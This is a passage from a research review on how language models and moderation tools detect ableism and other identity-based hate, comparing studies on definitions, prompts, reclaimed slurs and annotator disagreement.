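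Rizvi and colleagues based their suspicion on Llama Guard's relatively high agreement with one annotator who gave "non-neutral" labels to 99.3% of the items. "Non-neutral" probably doesn't mean "ableist" here, because the other annotators gave such labels to between 28% and 44% of items, whereas only 14% of all AUTALIC labels are "ableist".

The safety classifiers therefore seem to have done better by flagging fewer sentences. Llama Guard's flags were also much more accurate than chance, since 62 random flags would catch only about 8 ableist sentences. However, it missed nearly four in five ableist sentences. It may be catching the most blatant ones and missing implicit ableism, which would make it a poor choice for a moderator who wants to find patronising remarks.

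Safety training may not be the only reason for the higher scores, since GPT-OSS is also the largest of the eight models. Llama Guard and Dolphin Llama-3 make a closer comparison. They come from the same family and each have 8 billion parameters, but Dolphin's developer removed its safety training. Llama Guard's average F1 was 0.300, and Dolphin's was 0.205. This suggests that safety training helps, but one pair of models isn't much evidence, and the two differ in other ways.

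### Definitions of hate speech and sexism

Research on hate speech has tested definitions more carefully. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) broke 20 definitions, 18 published and two written by chatbots, into 14 components, such as the target and the kind of attack. They then recombined most of the components into new definitions with consistent wording. They tested three small models with these new definitions, with each dataset's own definition and with no definition. The scores below are macro F1, out of 100, without a definition and with the dataset's own.

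| Dataset | Llama-3 8B | Mistral 7B | Flan-T5-XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck (invented test sentences) | 84.82 → 76.72 | 78.57 → 75.10 | 72.18 → 75.95 |
| Learning from the Worst (sentences written to be difficult) | 72.07 → 73.86 | 56.05 → 53.83 | 60.99 → 62.43 |
| Measuring Hate Speech (social media comments) | 75.94 → 74.17 | 79.12 → 77.10 | 74.21 → 74.79 |

The definition lowered the score in five of nine cases, and scores fell by about one point on average. Only Flan-T5 improved on all three datasets. Llama-3's large drop on HateCheck may be misleading, because Melis and colleagues suspect that the model had seen that dataset in training, which would inflate the score it got without the definition.

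Adding detail to a definition can reduce the errors that detail addresses, but reducing false alarms may increase misses. Without a definition, Mistral wrongly flagged 34.8% of the misleading but harmless sentences in HateCheck. A definition stating that some offensive content isn't hate speech lowered this to 23.3%, but Mistral then missed more disguised hate. When the definition mentioned implicit hate, such as irony and stereotypes, Mistral missed less of it.

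Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, gave models wrong definitions to test whether they used the definitions at all. In one task, the models labelled posts as hate speech, offensive or normal, and were scored with the Matthews correlation coefficient (1 is perfect, 0 is chance). Adding a correct definition raised GPT-4's score from 0.33 to 0.36, Llama-3's from 0.14 to 0.23 and Mistral's from 0.01 to 0.12.

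In another experiment, GPT-4 scored 0.44 with correct definitions and 0.31 with wrong ones, almost as high as with none. The researchers also swapped the definitions, for example by putting the description of hate speech beside the label "normal". A model that followed the swapped definitions faithfully would score around 0 or lower. GPT-4 averaged 0.27, compared with 0.42 when the definitions matched. Evidently the definitions had some effect on its answers, but it relied largely on its existing associations with the labels.

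The small gains from correct definitions may partly be noise. With correct definitions, GPT-4 scored 0.36, 0.42 and 0.44 in different experiments, a wider range than its apparent gain of 0.03. Better explanations didn't guarantee better labels. When the prompt also included examples, GPT-4's explanations shared far more wording with human ones, but its classification score fell from 0.36 to 0.30.

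Experiments on sexism also give mixed results. *Explaining Matters* (2025) used definitions to generate extra training examples, which helped classifiers distinguish between kinds of sexism. The examples brought no particular benefit when classifiers only had to separate sexist from non-sexist text, the task closer to labelling sentences as ableist or not.

A newer model is still sensitive to the wording of a definition. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Terra on Arabic comments with the annotators' definition of sexism, which covers only sexism against women, and with a gender-neutral one. Changing the definition changed false alarms on Moroccan comments by about a quarter but did not reduce them similarly on Saudi ones. With the gender-neutral definition, the model had a precision of 0.65 and a recall of 0.88 on a mixture of dialects. Both prompts contained a definition,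 so this comparison can't show how well the model would do without one.

### Antisemitism, the closest existing test

The experiment closest to the one needed for ableism is about antisemitism. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism* (Patel, Mehta and Blackburn, 2025) asked eight open models to define antisemitism and then to classify 11,315 tweets, 17% of which were antisemitic. The human labels followed the definition of the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA), an intergovernmental body. Five of the eight models cited the IHRA in their definitions.

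The researchers started with a plain question and then tried progressively longer prompts.

| Prompt | Effect on F1 |
|---|---|
| Short IHRA definition | Little change or a slight fall for most models; a gain of 0.03 for QwQ 32B |
| IHRA definition with its examples of antisemitism | A gain over the short definition for most models, but a fall for Llama 8B and Mistral 24B |
| The same, with "Let's think step by step" | Mixed |
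| The same, with five specific steps | A gain of 0.03 to 0.13 over "Let's think step by step" |

The range in the last row covers six models. The researchers excluded the two Gemma models for poor performance, then ran each of the six 30 times on every tweet and took the majority answer. Llama 70B had the best F1, at 0.66.

The five steps told a model to break up the post, look for sarcasm, quotation and news reporting, decide whether the author was promoting antisemitism or raising awareness of it, compare the post with the IHRA definition, and judge the author's overall stance. The researchers then removed one step at a time. The steps about sarcasm and quotation, promotion or awareness, and overall stance helped most. Removing the reminder to apply the definition seemed to improve most models slightly.

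This is the best evidence, though far from conclusive, that models may need help applying a concept more than they need its definition. The short IHRA definition calls antisemitism "a certain perception of Jews" without specifying the perception, so it could hardly settle a difficult case. Patel and colleagues also recorded only whether a model mentioned the IHRA, not whether the model defined antisemitism well. A model could define it sensibly without the IHRA's examples about Israel, which many people dispute.

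Even with the reasoning steps, the models made some simple errors. All eight misjudged tweets in which a typing error turned "likes" into a slur, and tweets in which fans mentioned the baseball player Kiké Hernández. Some other apparent errors may have arisen because the human annotators could see images, links and replies that the models could not.

In the autism study, by contrast, reasoning steps hardly changed the average score. The instructions were similar in both studies, but Patel and colleagues compared specific steps with a general instruction to reason, keeping the definition and examples the same. The autism study compared its steps with a prompt containing different information, and it used mostly smaller models.

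### A fair test for ableism

A fair test would ask every model the same question about the same sentences and change only what comes before it. It would need at least five versions of the prompt:

- the question alone
- the question with irrelevant text of similar length
- the annotators' definition and labelling rules
- the model's own definition of ableism, which it had written earlier
- the annotators' definition and rules with specific reasoning steps

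The model's own definition of ableism is the most informative thing to add to the prompt. The model could already state everything in it, so if adding it improves the model's judgements, the model had knowledge that it wasn't using. Disabled judges would first need to grade the definition.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The annotators' definition helps, but the model's own does not | The model's concept was missing or different |
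| Both definitions help | The model had the concept but did not use it |
| Only the reasoning steps help | The model had difficulty applying the concept |
| Irrelevant text helps as much as a definition | The added text changed how readily the model flags, not what it understood |

Researchers would have to report precision and recall separately, since a definition can reduce false alarms just by making a model flag fewer sentences. They should also test the definitions on people to find out when a definition is enough to decide whether a sentence is ableist.

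AUTALIC has only about 60 sentences that all three annotators probably labelled ableist, too few to reliably detect a 10-percentage-point increase in recall from a new prompt. If the prompt changed the model's answer on 20% to 30% of the ableist sentences, researchers would need roughly 150 to 230 such sentences. They would also need a similar number of harmless sentences that are easy to mistake for ableist ones, such as quotations, jokes and statements by people who call themselves "aspies".

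## Ableism that models and moderation tools are not told to look for

Most of the experiments so far asked a model whether a text was ableist. In ordinary use, nobody asks that question. A recruiter asks a model for an opinion on a candidate, for example, or a moderation tool checks a text for insults and threats. Studies of tasks like these have found a lot of implicit ableism that models write and moderation tools let through. But a model that writes an ableist remark might still recognise it as ableist if asked.

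### Hiring conversations

Phutane, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *ABLEIST*, had six language models act as recruitment tools. Each model wrote conversations between two hiring managers about a candidate for a job as a software developer or school teacher, then estimated the candidate's chance of success. Every candidate was 35 and had five years' experience. The researchers varied disability (blindness, cerebral palsy or autism), gender, nationality and caste to make 47 profiles. Each model wrote five conversations for each profile and job, for a total of 2,820 conversations.

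They looked for eight harms drawn from disability studies. The examples below paraphrase the models' conversations, and the last column averages the six models.

| Harm | What counts | Example | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-size-fits-all ableism | Treating a disability as the same for everyone | Cerebral palsy might make it hard for him to interact with students | 90% |
| Infantilisation | Presenting the candidate as incapable or dependent | How would he keep an eye on a class? | 71% |
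| Technoableism | Presenting technology as the fix for a disability | With the right tools, they can match anyone's productivity | 92% |
| Anticipated ableism | Citing other people's likely prejudice | Some parents might be unsure about a blind teacher | 82% |
| Ability saviourism | Assuming that the candidate needs rescuing | We could give him a dedicated assistant | 90% |
| Inspiration porn | Admiring someone just for being disabled | Her background could inspire the students | 46% |
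| Superhumanisation | Crediting disability with extraordinary talents | Autistic people often have intense focus | 66% |
| Tokenism | Valuing someone for the company's diversity goals | Hiring them would improve our diversity | 65% |

At least one harm appeared in 99.7% of the conversations about disabled candidates, compared with 43.3% of those about a candidate with no listed identity. Superhumanisation was most common for autistic candidates. Gemini, for instance, described an autistic engineer as writing bug-free code. The last three harms in the table became 10% to 51% more frequent when the candidate also belonged to both a marginalised gender and a marginalised caste.

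The design made some of these harms hard to avoid. The prompt asked for an elaborate discussion of a candidate but supplied only a few facts, including the disability. A conversation also counted as harmful even if one manager voiced a prejudice and the other rejected it. Some of the remarks could be ordinary planning, since a blind developer may well use a screen reader.

The comparison with other candidates also has problems. The baseline profile listed disability as "None", and some models commented that this would save on accommodation costs, a comment that counted as a harm. The largest reported increase, 58-fold for tokenism, started from a baseline below 2%. That low baseline is to be expected, because a candidate with no listed identity can hardly help a company meet its diversity goals.

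In DisaBench, Kim and colleagues found harm in only 13.9% of responses to ordinary prompts about disability. One harmful response told a blind person to touch a hot pan to check whether an egg was cooked. The raters judged whether a response was harmful overall, which is a stricter test than checking for any trace of eight harms. The models and tasks also differed, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable.

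### How well the detector worked

GPT-5 labelled most of the hiring conversations. To check its labels, the researchers had four people with experience of disability review the eight measures. Three of the researchers then labelled 60 conversations in rounds of 20, discussing their disagreements after each round. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (which, like kappa, corrects for chance), rose from 0.37 to 0.71. Another 105 conversations brought the total for testing models to 165.

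The researchers used 100 of these conversations to choose the best prompts for GPT-5, then tested it on 60 others. Its macro F1 ranged from 0.78 to 0.88 across the eight harms, and about 85% of its labels were correct. This is fairly good validation for the individual harms, although the researchers judged GPT-5 against their own labels.

The 99.7% figure is less reliable, because a conversation counts towards it with only one positive label out of eight. If a detector wrongly reported each harm in 10% of harmless conversations, and its errors were independent, it would report at least one harm in 1 − 0.9⁸ = 57% of them. The errors probably aren't independent, and the 43.3% baseline suggests a lower rate of false alarms, but the frequencies of single harms are still more reliable than the 99.7% figure.

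The detector's results are better evidence about whether models recognise ableism than the conversations are. GPT-5 found subtle ableism in polite business talk reasonably well when told what to look for. Claude Sonnet 4 did almost as well on the first 100 conversations, with macro F1 scores from 0.70 to 0.91. Adding five labelled examples to the prompt raised GPT-5's scores by 0.02 to 0.12 for seven of the eight harms. But every prompt included a definition of the harm, so the results don't show what the models would have noticed without one.

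Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model that Phutane and colleagues fine-tuned on GPT-5's labels, did worse. They reported that it matched or beat the larger models, but the scores they call macro F1 equal the F1 for the harmful class alone, which penalises over-flagging less when harm is common. On the 60 held-out conversations, Llama's labels for ability saviourism had a recall of 0.97 but a precision of 0.56. Its accuracy was 60%, compared with 88% for GPT-5.

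The researchers didn't ask the six models that wrote the conversations to define ableism or to look for it in their own output. A model may write a prejudiced manager because such managers exist, and might criticise the manager's remarks if asked about them. The audit therefore shows that these models often produce ableist ideas in this setting, but not whether they understand ableism or would recognise it.

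### Moderation tools and polite text

The researchers also ran the conversations through Perspective, OpenAI's moderation tool, Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety and Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier. None of the four scored any conversation above 0.3, the threshold for flagging. This fits the earlier finding by Phutane and colleagues that toxicity classifiers rate ableist comments as far less toxic than disabled people do.

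The result isn't surprising, because these tools are meant to detect abuse and the managers are polite. It shows that a company can't rely on the tools to check a hiring system for ableism, not that they misread the conversations. CHAST, a model designed to detect covert threats to identity groups, did flag some of the conversations, though fewer than GPT-5 did.

Some ableist text has a cheerful tone. Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026), in *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, asked three models to write social media posts as disabled people and compared them with posts by disabled Reddit users. The models often idealised disabled people's lives and left out the difficulties. People may be more likely to post on Reddit when they need support, so the real posts could be gloomier than average. But the models also wrote more about topics such as careers and entertainment when the prompt didn't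 mention a disability. A filter for negative language would be unlikely to catch either pattern.

### Common-sense questions that assume no disability

A text can also overlook disabled people without mentioning disability. Halevy and colleagues found examples in their common-sense questions, 300 from each of three tests. One question is what people are if exercise seems foreign to them, and the official answer is "lazy". Annotators objected that people with long COVID may be physically unable to tolerate exercise. Another official answer is that people show sadness by frowning, which an annotator flagged for assuming that people communicate emotions through the face.

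The first answer insults people who can't exercise, while the second mostly fails to account for people who can't see a frown. The study's definition of ableism is much broader than hostile speech and covers both.

Five of the authors annotated the questions. The figure of about 15% ableist includes every question that at least one of two annotators with the relevant disability flagged. Both annotators flagged only 0% to 2% of the questions, depending on the test and the disability. For vision, this may be partly because glasses correct the annotators' impairments in most situations.

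The models were given the official answer and asked whether it would still be right if the person was autistic, was vision-impaired or had long COVID. Answering requires knowledge of how a disability affects everyday life, but it doesn't require looking for ableism or understanding what it is. A wrong answer is therefore not evidence that a model has the concept but fails to apply it.

The published results for GPT-4o-mini also appear to contain an error. In one test, annotators flagged six questions for vision, and the paper gives the model's recall as 0.06. That is impossible, because catching even one of the six would give 0.17. The figures make sense if the researchers reversed the two categories, and 0.06 is the share of harmless questions that the model flagged. The same correction produces plausible whole numbers for all nine combinations of test and disability.

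With this correction, GPT-4o-mini caught about 29 of the 174 ableist cases, or 17%, and wrongly flagged about 9% of the others. That is slightly better than chance, whereas several of the published scores are worse than chance. It missed 63 of the 65 ableist cases about autism. If the same error affects GPT-5, its best published balanced accuracy would fall from 0.59 to 0.41.

In a second task, the models chose an answer themselves after learning about the person's disability. On one test, GPT-4o-mini picked a different answer from the listed options 29% to 31% of the time, whichever disability the prompt named. Such similar rates suggest that many of these answers were ordinary mistakes. A run with no disability in the prompt would have shown how many, but the paper doesn't report one.

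### Neutral sentences scored as negative

Earlier research on automated tools found the opposite error. Venkit, Srinath and Wilson (2023), in *Automated Ableism*, tested four sentiment tools, which rate how positive or negative a text is, and two versions of the toxicity classifier Toxic-BERT. They put different words into otherwise identical sentences. TextBlob, one of the sentiment tools, gave "My neighbour is a tall person" a score of 0.00 and "My neighbour is a blind person" a score of −0.50.

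The researchers also replaced "disabled" and "disability" in real Reddit and Twitter posts with other terms. The original Toxic-BERT gave the posts an average toxicity score of 0.48 when the replacements were everyday terms such as "autistic", "deaf" and "mentally handicapped", and 0.08 when they were terms for non-disabled people, such as "neurotypical". A version trained on data intended to reduce bias gave averages of 0.25 and 0.06.

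Some of the terms were not neutral. Many people now find "mentally handicapped" offensive, and clinical terms such as "hearing loss" contain words that are negative in most contexts. The averages may therefore exaggerate the effect of a plain word like "deaf". Still, the difference between "tall" and "blind" shows that a tool can give a harmless sentence a worse score because of one word. Language models make a similar mistake when they flag reclaimed terms such as "aspie".

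### How one tool makes both errors

For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues tested five commercial moderation tools in 2024. The table shows the tools' errors on two datasets about many groups. The Social Bias Inference Corpus contains mostly implicit stereotypes, while HateXplain contains short posts with more explicit hate.

| Tool | Implicit: hateful text missed | Implicit: harmless text flagged | Explicit: hateful text missed | Explicit: harmless text flagged |
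|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 25% | 13% | 20% | 44% |
| Google | 22% | 50% | 4% | 77% |
| Microsoft | 42% | 32% | 10% | 61% |
| OpenAI | 53% | 9% | 9% | 41% |
| Perspective | 55% | 22% | 21% | 42% |

OpenAI's tool missed over half of the hateful text in the implicit set but flagged two-fifths of the harmless text in the explicit set. Most of the tools also often missed hate speech about disabled people. Google's tool instead wrongly flagged up to 99% of harmless sentences about disabled or Jewish people in ToxiGen, which is largely machine-written. The researchers also swapped identity words within sentences, but only 31 of the sentences concerned disability, too few for a firm conclusion.

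To find out why the tools made mistakes, Hartmann and colleagues estimated how much each word contributed to a sentence's score. Words such as "disabled" and "gay" contributed to false alarms, while words such as "brave", "strong" and "lucky" helped hateful sentences go undetected.

Suppose a simple moderation tool adds 0.4 to a sentence's score for "disabled", subtracts 0.3 for "brave" and flags anything above 0.3. It flags "I'm a disabled student", which scores 0.4, but not "You're so brave to leave the house", which scores −0.3. Lowering the threshold enough to catch the second sentence would also flag every sentence that scores zero. Real tools are more complicated, but they have the same problem when they score ableist sentences below harmless ones.

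Sometimes a tool misses hateful sentences mainly because its threshold for flagging them is too high. On ToxiGen, Perspective missed 75% of the hateful sentences and wrongly flagged only 1% of the harmless ones. But a random hateful sentence would score higher than a random harmless one about 83% of the time. A lower threshold would therefore have caught many more hateful sentences, though it would also have flagged more harmless ones.

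These tools return only scores, so their errors don't show whether they have a concept of ableism. Researchers will also soon be unable to repeat the tests on Perspective, which closes on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) discuss the consequences for research that used its scores as a standard measure. Jigsaw attributes the closure partly to lower demand for a standalone tool now that AI has advanced. Platforms that replace Perspective with a language model will at least be able to tell it to look for ableism.

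## Evidence from racism, sexism and other identity-based harms

Many of the errors models make on sentences about autism also occur with other groups. Models flag slurs that a writer quotes to condemn them, misjudge reclaimed words, and react to the mere mention of a group. When researchers change only the group named in a sentence, current models miss hate against disabled people about as often as hate against most other groups. But this test can only use sentences that make sense for every group, so it leaves out much of what makes ableism distinctive.

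### The same sentence about different groups

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) contains 3,728 short sentences grouped into 29 functional tests, each of which checks one skill. The researchers wrote the tests after interviewing 21 people who work on online hate at charities and similar organisations. Eighteen tests contain only hateful sentences, and the other 11 contain harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones. For example, "[Group] are scum" is hateful, but a sentence calling that statement deeply hurtful is not.

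HateCheck leaves out material on which informed people disagree, such as humour. Its annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.93, compared with 0.25 for AUTALIC, so a model's errors on HateCheck are much easier to interpret.

The table shows how often models misjudged five kinds of sentence. The figures for Perspective come from Röttger and colleagues, who tested it in December 2020. The others come from Melis and colleagues, who averaged each model's errors over many definitions of hate speech.

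| Kind of sentence | Perspective | Llama-3 8B | Mistral 7B | Flan-T5-XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes hate to condemn it (harmless) | 84% | 94% | 77% | 85% |
| Condemns hate without quoting it (harmless) | 82% | 80% | 42% | 69% |
| Uses a reclaimed slur (harmless) | 72% | 71% | under 24% | 48% |
| Negates a hateful phrase (harmless) | 96% | 37% | under 24% | 22% |
| Demeans a group without slurs or threats (hateful) | 15% | under 6% | 42% | 29% |

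The small language models handled negation far better than Perspective had, but they handled quotation almost as badly. Llama-3 flagged nearly every quotation, even though HateCheck may have been in its training data.

Röttger and colleagues made many of the sentences by filling templates with the names of seven groups in turn. Each group has 421 matching sentences, 325 of them hateful. These are the shares that three classifiers judged correctly. The two BERT models differ only in the tweets used to train them.

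| Target group | BERT, first dataset | BERT, second dataset | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 35% | 52% | 81% |
| Trans people | 69% | 69% | 81% |
| Gay people | 74% | 74% | 81% |
| Black people | 70% | 72% | 81% |
| Disabled people | 71% | 37% | 80% |
| Muslims | 72% | 74% | 80% |
| Immigrants | 71% | 59% | 81% |

A program that flagged everything would score 77%, so Perspective's uniform results are less impressive than they look. The second BERT model classified only about 156 of the disability sentences correctly, so it missed at least 169 of the 325 hateful ones. The first BERT model did not have this problem, so the weakness probably came from the training data.

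Newer models do much better. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, ran HateCheck on four current models: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. All four had a balanced accuracy above 0.95. MiniMax wrongly flagged 27 of the 173 sentences that quote hate to condemn it (16%), a much lower rate than those in the table above. But HateCheck has been public for years, so some of the improvement may come from training on it.

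Wang and Song also measured how much more often each model missed hateful sentences about one group than the same sentences about the other six. No model missed sentences about disabled people significantly more often. For women, the miss rate was 8.3 percentage points higher with Hy4 and 4.4 points higher with DeepSeek. Hy4 classed "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of an individual, but the same sentence about trans people as hate speech.

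The researchers then added HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex among the protected characteristics. Hy4's excess for women fell only to 6.7 points and DeepSeek's to 2.6, and neither change was significant. Hy4 evidently used the definition, which doesn't list immigration status. It now missed 13 sentences about immigrants that it had previously caught, on the grounds that the definition left immigrants out.

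This looks a lot like a gap between having a concept and applying it. Without the definition, Hy4 missed even "Women are just so sickening", which clearly attacks women as a group. Some of its other misses have an innocent explanation, because people say "women like you" in personal quarrels, and the definition doesn't settle whether such a remark attacks women as a group.

The result for disabled people is reassuring only about open hostility, because each template has to make sense and keep the same label for all seven groups. This excludes remarks such as praise for leaving the house, questions about how many surgeries someone has had, or hopes that a doctor will fix them. Versions for other languages follow the same design. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten more languages but omits reclaimed slurs, because most of the languages have no direct equivalents, and *SEAHateCheck* (2026)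 extends the approach to Southeast Asia.

### Coded and polite prejudice

Implicit hate speech conveys prejudice through stereotypes, irony or coded terms. *Latent Hatred* (2021) examined 100 implicitly hateful posts that its best classifier had missed. Coded symbols, such as abbreviations of white-supremacist slogans, appeared in 15%. Another 19% relied on an implied connection between phrases, as in "I like him and he's white", and 7% used elaborate metaphors. A model can decode a symbol if it knows what the symbol stands for, but it has to infer what "and" implies in the quoted sentence. The paper's classifiers also too often flagged posts containing words such as "Jew" and "Black".

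Some early language models also flagged harmless text as hateful. In *Don't Go To Extremes*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 2, Mixtral and GPT-3.5 on three datasets of implicit hate. On the Latent Hatred posts, Mixtral's recall exceeded its precision by 20 to 50 percentage points, depending on the prompt, so it flagged far too many posts. GPT-3.5 was more balanced and erred slightly towards missing hate.

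One harmless example was a headline about vandals targeting a Black woman's home. Llama 2 and Mixtral over-flagged much less on ToxiGen, where the harmless sentences tend to mention either a group or a sensitive topic but not both. The combination therefore seems to trigger the over-flagging, and it is common in news reports and in people's accounts of discrimination. Kim and Lee (2025) blame this over-sensitivity for missed hate as well as false alarms in *Selective Demonstration Retrieval for Improved Implicit Hate Speech Detection*.

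Examples in the prompt helped more here than with autism. *Label-aware Hard Negative Sampling Strategies with Momentum Contrastive Learning* (2024) reports scores out of 100 for four models on the same Latent Hatred data, with and without examples.

| Model | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 72.0 | 75.3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 15.8 | 72.2 |
| Llama-3 8B | 37.4 | 73.2 |
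| Llama-3 70B | 73.9 | 77.0 |

The two largest gains probably don't show that models learned what implicit hate is. A score of 15.8 is so low that refusals or badly formatted answers seem a likelier cause than poor judgement, and examples show a model how to answer. The two models that already scored above 70 gained only about three points.

Disability does not seem unusually hard for commercial moderation tools either. Hartmann and colleagues calculated, for each group, how often each tool scored a hateful sentence higher than a harmless one. On ToxiGen, OpenAI's tool did so 93% of the time for disability, compared with 82% to 87% for the seven other groups. The Amazon, Microsoft and Perspective tools also ranked sentences about disability at least as well as those about most other groups, on both ToxiGen and a set of news-site comments. Google's tool was the exception, at 41% on ToxiGen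 and 45% on the comments, which is worse than chance. Half of the sentences used to calculate each group's figure came from the dataset as a whole, which narrows the differences between groups.

A detector's results for a particular group can also change with the test material. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) repeated an earlier study of how well detectors catch hate written by language models. On the new texts about gay people, Perspective flagged 87 hateful samples correctly and 508 harmless ones wrongly, a precision of 15%. It had shown no such pattern on the earlier study's texts. A single dataset is therefore weak evidence that a tool treats one group worse than another.

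### Slurs quoted in order to object

Philosophers distinguish using a word from mentioning it. Someone who calls a woman a slur uses the word, while someone who quotes the slur to object to it only mentions it. Counterspeech, meaning replies that challenge hate, often has to mention what it opposes.

In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) paired hateful statements with replies by human experts. When they asked GPT-4 whether each text used or mentioned hateful language, it wrongly classified 20% of the replies as uses. When they asked whether each text was hate speech, it flagged 8.9% of the replies and missed 20% of the hateful statements. Across the hate speech and misinformation results combined, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies it had misclassified as uses, compared with 4.5% of those it had classified correctly.

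That link suggests that misreading a mention contributes to the false alarms, but it does not prove this, because a confusingly written reply could cause both errors.

GPT-4 wrongly flagged 12.2% of replies defending Jewish people, 9.1% of those defending people of colour and none of those defending disabled people. GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged 4% of replies defending disabled people. This is some evidence that models do not over-flag quotations more often when they concern disability, but expert replies to obvious hate are easier to classify than an autistic person's account of an argument with a relative.

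Instruction helped a great deal. The researchers tried three additions to the prompt.

| Addition to GPT-4's prompt | Counterspeech wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| None | 8.9% |
| Examples of use and mention | 5.0% |
| An explanation of the distinction | 5.4% |
| Explanation, examples and step-by-step reasoning | 1.6% |

With all the help, GPT-4 still caught 77.6% of the hateful statements, compared with 80.0% before, so it hadn't simply become more lenient. The published percentages correspond to a drop from about 23 errors to 4 among roughly 259 replies, which is a large effect in a small sample. The instruction here addressed one specific mistake, while the general statements about autism that researchers gave to models in the AUTALIC experiments had a less specific purpose.

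*Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (Yadav and Bhardwaj, 2026) uses a stricter test, built from pairs of sentences in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Both sentences in a pair contain the same misogynistic slur, and a classifier gets credit only if it judges both correctly. The best simple classifier had an accuracy of 0.93 but got only 82% of the pairs right. Its only mistakes were on 14 of the 72 sentences that the test counts as using a slur. It correctly flagged none of the 72 that condemned one, although Yadav and Bhardwaj describe the result as a failure on counterspeech.

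Some of those mistakes are debatable. The researchers' main example of a "use" translates as "She was called [slur]", which reports an insult and doesn't necessarily endorse it. A leading language model agreed with the researchers on every sentence, but it had helped to write the test, and it marked two sentences of this kind as borderline. Its perfect score is therefore weak evidence of how a model would do on a new test. The pairing is a good idea, and AUTALIC's training sentences, "I am not autistic" and "At least I am not autistic", already form such a pair.

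### Reclaimed slurs and who is speaking

For reclaimed words, the right label can depend on the speaker. In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024), Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues turned tweets by non-binary people into 109 templates and inserted eight LGBTQ slurs. Six transgender or non-binary annotators judged the resulting posts twice, once assuming the writer belonged to the group the slur targets and once assuming the writer did not. They found 15.5% of the posts harmful under the first assumption and 82.4% under the second.

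When three language models were given no information about the author, their best F1 was 0.36 on the labels for insider authors and 0.72 on the labels for outsider authors. Dorn and colleagues take this to mean that the models treat everyone as an outsider. But most of the difference comes from the proportion of posts labelled harmful in each set. A program that flagged every post would get about 0.27 on the insider labels and 0.90 on the outsider labels, and the second score is higher than any of the models achieved. A model that doesn't know who wrote a post also can't match both sets of labels.

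The fairer test uses 464 posts whose wording makes clear that the writer is an insider, for instance by saying "us". F1 was even lower on these, at most 0.24 with any prompt. The published recall figures all fit a total of 15 harmful posts, so precision was bound to be low. The same figures can be used to estimate how many of the roughly 449 harmless posts each model flagged.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 13B |
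|---|---|---|
| Definition of harm only | about 60% | about 45% |
| Also states that the author is an insider | about 35% | about 45% |
| Also gives four worked examples | – | about 15% |

The first row shows a real failure, because the models flagged about half of the harmless posts even though the clue was in the text. The last row shows that Llama 2 could use the information once examples had shown it how. Its recall on harmful posts by outsiders also rose from 0.54 to 0.81, so it had not just become more lenient. This is better evidence than the autism studies that a model can have relevant information but need help applying it. However, the models are old, and the explanations given with the examples partly revealed the rule.

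Taking the speaker's identity into account does not always improve how language models judge hate speech. *Who Speaks Matters* (2024) found that signs of a speaker's ethnicity, including dialect, could reverse models' judgements of whether a text was hateful. Guessing identity may not help much either. The system in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (2026) estimated from tweets and profiles whether Italian and Spanish writers were LGBTQ, but it recognised reclaimed slurs only about as well as a standard classifier without that step.

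Members of the same group also disagree about reclaimed words. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked Black people, LGBTQ people and women to annotate 300 posts containing the n-word, the f-word (here an anti-gay slur) or the b-word. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.21 for the b-word. Low agreement like that among the AUTALIC annotators therefore also occurs with language about groups other than autistic people.

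Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested four general language models and four moderation models on those posts. The models agreed poorly with the majority of annotators, with kappas between −0.10 and 0.30, and all eight did worst on the n-word. WildGuard, a moderation model, flagged every reclaimed use. Chance and Chang suggest that such models may recognise Black people's language least well. Disagreement among the annotators may also explain the pattern, because the models did worse on the terms where annotators agreed less with each other, and a majority label is hard to match when annotators are almost evenly split. The annotators were also told to assume that the author was an insider, while the paper mentions only a definition of the task when describing the models' basic prompt.

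Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use improved F1 for GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and two of the moderation models, but lowered it for Llama 3 and WildChat. ShieldGemma's F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64, mainly because its scores fell for both reclaimed and derogatory posts.

The definitions had a clearer effect on the models' explanations. Words such as "camaraderie" and "pride" became common, and "reclamatory" became the most distinctive word in explanations of why a use of the n-word was *not* reclaimed. A model can evidently repeat a definition's vocabulary whatever its decision, so a well-phrased explanation is poor evidence that the definition guided that decision.

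### Attitudes of the people who label sexism

If annotators' attitudes affect their labels, a model's score depends partly on which annotators the researchers recruited. In *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes*, Jiang, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024) gave crowd workers three psychological questionnaires and compared the results with the workers' labels on two datasets.

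People who scored higher on neosexism, roughly the belief that women no longer face discrimination and ask for too much, were less likely to label a text sexist. People with a stronger social dominance orientation, a preference for some groups ranking above others, were also less likely to do so. But people who scored higher on right-wing authoritarianism, which combines deference to authority with attachment to convention, were more likely to. This may be because they object to crude language in general, in which case their label would reflect a judgement about crudeness rather than sexism.

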